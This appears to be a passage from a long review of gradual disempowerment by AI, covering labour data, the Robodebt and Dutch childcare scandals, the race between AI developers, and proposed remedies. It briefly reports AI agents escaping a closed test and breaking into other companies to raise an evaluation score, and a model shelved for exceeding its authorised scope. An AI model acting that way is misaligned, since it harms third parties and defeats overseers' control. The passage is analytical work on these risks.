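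Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. Developers use such ratings to train their models, so this may be a case of Goodhart's law, in which approval rises as the advice gets worse for the user. Some people may also like being told what to do. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

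Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the new study contains little about institutions. It examines one conversation at a time, so it cannot show whether a ministry's officials defer to AI, or whether anyone could replace the system they use. Under its definition, a doctor who can no longer find adenomas unaided is not disempowered unless the loss distorts her beliefs, judgements or actions. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link but do not test it: people who let AI speak for them may outcompete people who don't, and so spread work that reflects nobody's values.

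### Whether the job losses have arrived

The argument about bargaining power and the layoff model both imply that firms will need fewer workers. So far, American data hardly show this. According to SIEPR, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points between 2022 and 2026 among the fifth of workers whose occupations are most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. In the Census survey, only 5% of firms reported any effect of AI on employment, and as many reported gains as losses. A large Danish study found that AI changed what workers did but not their hours or earnings.

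Young people may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of early-career workers fell in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The decline began in 2022, when AI could do very little of this work. Interest rates were rising at the time, and technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. With additional controls, the decline is noticeable only from 2024, which makes AI a more plausible cause, but it is still unclear how much of the decline AI caused.

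The numbers are small, but this result matters to the argument because Kulveit and colleagues predicted that employers would stop training people before AI could do the whole job. If firms stop hiring junior programmers, they may have nobody in 15 years who can check the code AI writes, even if no experienced programmer loses a job.

Employment at firms that bought AI services grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted them, and the firms that spent most per employee accounted for the growth. This contradicts the idea that adopters immediately shed staff. It fits the claim about selection fairly well, because firms that use AI are growing, but growing firms may just have more money to spend on AI. The aggregate data are therefore evidence against a collapse having already begun, but they cannot rule out a later one, since most firms still use AI for one or two functions. ZDNET's *New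 MIT jobs report* (2026) describes a research forecast of a "rising tide" instead of a sudden wave, with AI able to do most of the text-based tasks studied at a minimally acceptable standard by 2029.

### Robodebt

Evidence of how hard it can be to contest or reverse automated decisions has to come from older, simpler systems. From 2016 the Australian government used a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A computer compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not explain a difference, the computer divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

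Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The computer would spread her total earnings of A$26,000 evenly over the year, counting A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no work, and issue a demand that she pay benefits back. Before the change, officials checked about 20,000 cases a year and obtained payslips from employers. Afterwards the system could start 20,000 a week, and recipients had to find the payslips themselves, though these might be several years old.

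The scheme pursued a measured saving, since the government had budgeted to recover more than a billion dollars. A royal commission later found that lawyers in the responsible department had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way would be unlawful without new legislation. Recipients, welfare organisations and some of the agency's own staff complained within months of the national launch. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the government did not appeal and kept sending out demands.

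A court case ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, helped a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, to sue, but the agency reduced her debt to zero. A second client, Deanna Amato, continued her case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no legal basis. The next year it promised to refund A$721 million. It gave up claims of about A$1.8 billion in total when it settled a class action, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The correction came more than three years after the national launch and five years after the first legal warning.

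By the end, the scheme had cost the government far more than it had recovered, which presumably no minister wanted. While it ran, however, ministers could report savings, and the people who objected could not stop it. This was an externality, and it became a loss for everyone only when a court made the government bear the cost.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. After a scandal in 2013 over foreigners who had claimed Dutch benefits, politicians of nearly all parties demanded a tougher approach, and the authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its extra work on fraud. It also applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her own contribution might have to repay all of it.

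From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk and sent the riskiest to officials for checking. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that not having Dutch nationality raised the score, and that officials were not told why the model had picked someone. Parents could hardly contest a suspicion that the official handling their file could not explain. The model helped select the people to whom the rule was applied, but the harshness came mainly from the rule itself, which people had written.

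The objectors included the national ombudsman, who criticised the authority in 2017, and Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for several hundred families. Also in 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors set the advice aside. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL kept asking for documents. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month, about six years after the authority had stopped the benefits of González Pérez's clients. By 2025 the state had recognised around 40,000 parents as victims and was still compensating them.

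In both cases, the institution could still do without its software, and the government could have stopped at any time, as it eventually did. Correction depended on lawyers, courts, journalists and elected politicians who did not answer to the agency and could get its records. Their success is evidence against the claim that automated decisions are already irreversible, though it is weaker than it seems because we hear mostly about errors that somebody exposed. The agencies' own lawyers and front-line staff were best placed to notice a problem but had the least influence over it.

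### The race between AI developers

AI developers are the closest thing to a current test of whether people continue with something they say they dislike. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. One would expect this of a company if stopping alone would only let a rival take the lead.

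In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test and broken into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. A week later, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

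The letter asked for the ability to slow down but did not commit anyone to doing so. A copy of the list of signatories from the day of publication has 267 anonymous entries, nearly a quarter of the total. Those people may have thought that signing openly would harm them at work. The signatories were a small minority of the staff at companies as large as Google and Meta, so the letter shows that people at the top of the industry were concerned, but not that most employees were.

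In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The rest would need other companies to join, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes that they might need exemptions from competition law even to discuss joining.

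The heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, agreed with Amodei. In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the investment firm Invesco doubted that the companies were serious. Others rejected the idea of slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to, although he had held back one of Meta's own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The Associated Press reported that President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

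OpenAI slowed down on its own several times. It paused part of its training for two weeks over the summer. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The company complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

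On the same day, Amodei (2026) called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It would also voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

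Critics thought the delay amounted to very little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) optimistically assumes that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each would then add 12 weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would otherwise have begun, and that the company kept releasing products on schedule before it sold shares to the public on 19 November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller experiments continued during the delay. Amodei, however, called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

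### Whether the developers are trapped

Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but racing is also what companies would do if they liked the race. Consider three kinds of developer, who rank the possible outcomes differently:

| What the developer prefers | Ranking, best first | Response to a general slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| To slow down together | All slow; race alone; all race; slow alone | Keeps to it if others do |
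| To get ahead while others slow | Race alone; all slow; all race; slow alone | Wants it, but cheats if it can |
| To race | Race alone; all race; all slow; slow alone | Opposes it |

Three kinds of developer would all race as long as the others do, so the race itself doesn't show which kind they are. The first two kinds would be better off if everyone slowed down. The first would slow down if the others did, so its problem is coordination. The second would keep racing even then, so a slowdown needs enforcement. The third prefers the race to a general slowdown, and if even one important developer is of this kind, the race is not an outcome that every participant rejects.

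Amodei's and Altman's statements fit the first two rows. Amodei's demand for a law points to the second, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his reasoning that self-regulation fails because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. Zuckerberg's position looks more like the third. These statements are weak evidence, however, because a company that expects no agreement loses nothing by calling for one, and may gain from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI start-up, makes that accusation in the Freedom Bunker article.

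Actions that companies have paid for are better evidence, and they fit the simple dilemma less well. In the table, no developer would slow down alone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both did for a few weeks. One explanation is that a developer bears part of the harm itself. If an agent breaks into another company, its developer could be sued and lose customers, so some caution is in the developer's interest whatever its rivals do. Other people bear the rest of the harm, and no company has slowed down as much as its own leaders consider necessary.

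Amodei also argues that competition can reward caution. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that once they tell the companies they turned down, those companies become interested in it too. This "race to the top" resembles what happens when parents can see a college's pastoral care and choose the college for it. It protects only what recruits and customers notice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that it works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which pushes everyone else to go faster.

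None of these leaders wants to stop. Amodei calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable, and OpenAI considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. At least some of them object to the present speed, but the alternative they prefer would still lead to AI that does most of the work of developing AI, only later and with more checks. They are few enough that an agreement is conceivable. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) lists only five companies that had been able to spend what a leading model costs, and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two that set the pace. But an agreement between those two would leave out Google, whose releases continued through the autumn, and the Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are at most 6 to 12 months behind.

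## What could interrupt the process

An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic might slow their race, but it would not help a ministry that chases a bad measure, or an agency whose staff can no longer check its software. The argument about disempowerment combines several mechanisms, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another:

| Mechanism | What could stop it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
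| A bad measure | Someone who notices the damage and can change the measure | A bargain between institutions that all keep using it |
| A collective action problem | A bargain or rule that someone enforces | A better measure |
| Selection | A rule that binds every competitor | Restraint by some of them |
| Loss of bargaining power | Votes, property or work that others cannot ignore | Cheaper bargaining for people with nothing to offer |
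| Loss of skill and authority | Staff who keep practising and can overrule the software | A right to object that nobody has the skill to use |

### An adviser for everyone

People might keep their influence if they saw in time that they were about to lose it. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that most of the problem would disappear if everyone had a capable AI representative that was loyal to them. It could invest a person's savings as skilfully as anyone else's, and warn shareholders or voters if they were about to lose control of their company or government.

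This only works if the representative is loyal to its user rather than the company that sells it. Greenblatt would therefore require AI companies to let outsiders adjust their models, so suppliers could compete to offer the most loyal version. He calls his proposals quick guesses. He also doubts that everyone would lose power without them, though he thinks a small group might end up with much of it.

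Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, replies that companies and governments will have AI too. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers than her own, but can sometimes outwit them because they are human. A company that relied on AI could pay for far more computing power than she could. It would also coordinate better than it does now, because its AI systems could share information that employees fail to pass on. Millions of people's AI representatives, with their different aims, would find it harder to act together.

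Kulveit accepts that people would be better off with representatives than without them, but he thinks people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. His own argument gives reasons to expect states to lose that commitment, and he does not show how to meet this requirement.

A small experiment supports his worry about unequal representatives. In December 2025 Anthropic ran a one-week marketplace for 69 of its employees, in which its Claude models did all the negotiating (*Project Deal*). Stronger models got better prices, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, and the people with weaker agents did not notice. Each participant had only $100 to spend, so little was at stake, but people who cannot tell that they have a bad representative have no reason to replace it. The gap might narrow as AI improves. Shahidi, Rusak and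 colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect further improvements in an agent to add less and less beyond some point.

One reader of Greenblatt's post asked what a representative could do for a labourer whom robots outperform, since he would have nothing to bargain with. Greenblatt answered that people should use their power while they still have it. The reader doubted that they could, because companies and governments with expert staff will get more out of AI as long as the user's skill matters, and by the time it no longer does, the labourer will have lost his job. Another reader objected that the powerful are not a single group, and expected some of them to defend a scheme that gave everyone a representative while others tried to corrupt it.

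One of Kulveit's co-authors has written that the open question is whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines several states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a treaty that people had missed. They might also rush to commit to demands they could not withdraw. States with weaker diplomats might reject a complicated treaty for fear of a trap.

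What could interrupt the process probably depends on the kind of problem. In a coordination trap, good advisers might be enough, because each university would leave the ranking if it were confident the others would too. In the dilemma over teaching budgets, every president already understands the situation. A perfectly loyal adviser would still recommend moving the money, unless it could arrange a deal the others had to keep.

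### Making bargains cheap

Ronald Coase argued that people can solve externality problems by bargaining, provided that bargaining takes little time and money. Suppose noise from a workshop costs the dentist next door £60 a week, and soundproofing would cost the workshop £40 a week. If the workshop has a right to make noise, the dentist can pay it £50 a week to install the soundproofing, and each gains £10 a week. If she has a right to quiet, the workshop installs it at its own expense, because that is cheaper than compensating her. The noise stops in both cases, and the law determines only who pays to stop it.

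If negotiating and enforcing the first deal costs £25 a week, however, the deal will not happen, because the two sides would gain only £20 between them. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. If AI agents could do the same work for £1, the deal would be worth making.

Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines such deals everywhere in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. In one of his examples, a child with asthma lives on a street where a delivery company wants to drive. The family's agent names a price for the diesel fumes, and the lorry's agent either pays a "clean air fee" or picks another route. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and tell a factory what it would have to pay to pollute more. Bargains like these make those who cause harm bear its cost, which removes the reason separate choices add up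 to bad outcomes. Obadia (2026) sets out a similar programme for the British research agency ARIA, in which agents negotiate for people and verify that others keep their agreements.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect transaction costs to fall, but warn that everyone can have good reason to adopt AI agents and still get a poor result. If AI can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, applicants send far more of them, and employers find it harder to pick the right person. Platforms may also supply agents that steer users towards what the platform prefers to sell. Cheap agents can therefore create new externalities while helping to resolve existing ones.

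Capable agents do not necessarily organise themselves. Imas and Krishnan gave several AI agents one good each and made each agent want a different one. With 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the barter attempts succeeded. A central planner helped slightly. When the agents could issue IOUs, they discussed using them as money, but the IOUs never became money. Every agent got what it wanted once the researchers added an exchange with money. This was a very simple test, and better models might do better, but here the agents depended on an institution that people had designed.

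### Where bargains break down

If a deal needs everyone's consent, each person can hold out for more. Suppose a developer would pay ten households up to £200,000 in total, and each household would accept £10,000. If several households demand £50,000 each, the deal may collapse even though all ten would have gained from it.

Krier's remedy is a bargaining club. Each household privately states the lowest sum it would accept, the software makes a single offer to the developer, and every household receives the same price. He thinks households would then do best by being honest, but this depends on how the software sets the price. If it uses the highest sum that any household states, one household can raise everybody's payment to £15,000 by exaggerating. If it fixes the price at £15,000 in advance, households gain nothing by exaggerating, but one that really needs £25,000 will block the deal,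 even though the developer could easily afford that sum.

Krier would also tax people on the price they claim, to make bluffing expensive. The tax would discourage holdouts, but it would also charge people for being truly attached to their homes, and it needs an authority that can collect it.

Unequal starting positions are a more serious problem. If the workshop has the right to make noise and the dentist can spare only £30 a week, she cannot buy quiet that is worth £60 to her. Krier acknowledges that wealth affects what people can bid, and that deciding who starts with which rights is a political choice. He suggests free basic agents for poor people, and equal votes instead of payments on some community questions. But a free agent would still have little to bargain with if its user had no money. Easier bargaining helps people use the power they already have, but does not replace power they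 have lost. On the island where the king found oil, the farmers' agents could negotiate flawlessly and still have nothing he wanted.

Someone also has to enforce the bargain. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that rulers cannot credibly promise not to misuse their power later, because no outside authority can hold them to a contract. The king could take the farmers' money this year and neglect their roads the next. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make broken promises politically damaging, which would help citizens who can still vote out a government or withhold something it needs. He also accepts that courts must enforce ordinary contracts, and that the state must prohibit some things, such as making a deadly pathogen, instead of letting people put a price on them.

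Bargaining is also difficult when people disagree about the size of the harm, as Andrei and Garlappi (2025) point out in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*. They propose payments that depend on how far each participant's action is from the market average, at a rate tied to a result that everyone can observe. Participants would not have to agree on the harm beforehand. If the scheme covered replacing staff with AI, companies that replaced more than the average would pay the others. But a company that expected to pay would have a reason to stay out, so the scheme would probably have to be compulsory.

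### What happens when people delegate cooperation

An agent that cannot change its decision might help with broken promises. Researchers have tested this with collective-risk games, in which a group must reach a shared target or risk losing what it has. For example, six players might have £40 each and need to put a total of £120 into a pot over several rounds. If everyone pays £20, they all keep £20. But each player would prefer the others to pay more, and low contributions in the first round can make people give up or retaliate.

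Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, found that people cooperated more when an artificial agent played on their behalf. In a review of this research, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, report that groups using agents succeeded more often, whether participants chose a ready-made agent or programmed their own. This is probably because committing to a strategy in advance prevents people from reacting in anger to what others do. Even when participants could revise their programs, a bad first round affected them less than it did groups playing without agents. People also cooperated more through agents in experiments with public goods games, in which players pay for something that benefits everyone.

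Delegation had drawbacks. In the collective-risk games, some participants ended up with much more than others, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play the game themselves than delegate. Han and colleagues also describe experiments in which delegation made people more dishonest, particularly when they could choose an agent that would cheat without being told to. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) adds that an artificial agent may carry out instructions that a human would refuse.

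People also behave differently towards machines than towards other people. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a large experiment in which participants showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that their opponent was a language model. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* concludes that AI does not consistently strengthen or weaken cooperation.

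Collective-risk games are also easier to solve than the universities' dilemma. If the other five players have paid £100, the sixth protects her own money by paying the last £20. A university never reaches a point at which its own restraint benefits it in this way. The public goods games are closer to the universities' situation, but they do not test whether cooperative agents would survive selection, because a generous player loses only a little money, while a generous company can go bankrupt.

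### Rules that bind every competitor

A binding rule changes the incentive directly. Each of the ten universities gains 2.5 by moving money out of teaching. Suppose a law forbids this, with a fine of 6 and a 50% chance of detection. The expected fine of 3 exceeds the gain, so all ten keep the money in teaching and end at 0 instead of −2. Without the law, a university that kept its money in teaching while the other nine moved theirs would have ended at −4.5. The law removes this disadvantage because the other nine face the same fine. It also stops selection from favouring universities that spend less on teaching.

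The law works only if inspectors catch enough violations. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed 25, and a government may hesitate to impose a fine that could close a university. The rule is itself a target, so universities would also have a reason to count other spending as teaching. If the ranking rewards the wrong things, the law limits the damage but doesn't improve the ranking.

International rules are hard to enforce because no court can reliably compel a state. If one country restricts how far companies may replace people with AI and another does not, the first country's companies may lose customers to the second's, and its government comes under pressure to relax the rules. Governments then face the same dilemma as the companies they regulate. Developers' voluntary pledges are even weaker than international rules because no court enforces them.

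International rules can work under favourable conditions. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined. A fund later helped poorer countries with the costs of complying, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. The agreement benefited because substitutes were available and air samples could reveal cheating.

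Independent inspection can curb cheating, as it did in Soviet whaling. The Soviet Union belonged to the International Whaling Commission, but its fleets secretly broke the commission's limits, and the inspectors on board were Soviet. Illegal catches fell sharply after foreign observers joined the ships in 1972.

Some rules about AI would probably be easier to enforce than others. Inspectors could visit large data centres and check what the computers were doing, if governments let them in. It would be much harder to find out whether a foreign ministry's officials still made their own decisions or merely approved what an AI system proposed. A government might also refuse inspection for military reasons.

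### Keeping people who can still decide

Sahoo proposes protecting people's capacity to govern even when this is inefficient. Only a supermajority could change the budgets of institutions that prevent slow-building dangers, so a crisis could not drain them. People would have to deliberate about the most important decisions themselves, partly to keep in practice. People from different regions and generations would discuss in forums whether AI systems still reflected their values. Limits on corporate political spending and on the movement of money would keep economic trouble from spreading to politics and culture.

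Sahoo admits that these protections have drawbacks. Prevention budgets would sit untouched even when money was needed for a crisis, and human deliberation would slow decisions down. Separating the domains could also prevent one from helping another. A government that taxes AI companies to support people without work is using politics to repair the economy, so the barriers would have to stop harmful influence without stopping help. They could also face legal obstacles, as in 2010, when the US Supreme Court struck down limits on independent political spending by companies.

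In Sahoo's simulations, institutions without protections pass the point of no return after about 18 years. Giving people formal ways to challenge AI decisions, or reserving some attention for high-impact problems, delays this to about 25 years, and protected budgets delay it to about 38. Because capacity can only fall in the published equation, a delay from 18 to 38 years amounts to assuming that protected budgets roughly halve the rate of loss. Evidence from real institutions is needed to test whether they would.

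Competition could also remove the protections. Suppose a bank spends £2 million a year on analysts who could take over its lending if its AI failed. The chance of a serious failure is one in fifty each year. Without the analysts, a failure would cost the bank £50 million and its customers and other banks £100 million. The analysts prevent a total expected loss of £3 million a year, which is more than they cost. But the bank's share of that loss is only £1 million, so it is better off dismissing them. A law that required every bank to keep such analysts would solve this problem, as would one that made the bank pay for all the damage.

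Sahoo's reasoning also suggests that institutions unwilling to pay to rebuild lost capacity would be tempted to stop paying for capacity they still had. A constitutional rule could prevent this if people adopted it before they became dependent on AI. Courts and ministries might also keep their protections longer than companies, because no rival can drive them out of business. Armed forces, where losing control is most dangerous, would be the most likely to get exemptions, since a country that waits for people to deliberate may fear losing to one that does not.

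The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on the risk that powerful institutions will stop needing people, argues that institutional protections alone will not be stable. It proposes spreading technology that keeps people economically useful, so that institutions still have a reason to bargain with them. Greenblatt is sceptical, because companies already have enormous incentives to build such tools, and faster progress in general may not prolong the period in which people's work matters. The tools would preserve people's bargaining power only while a person working with AI was worth more to an employer than AI working alone.
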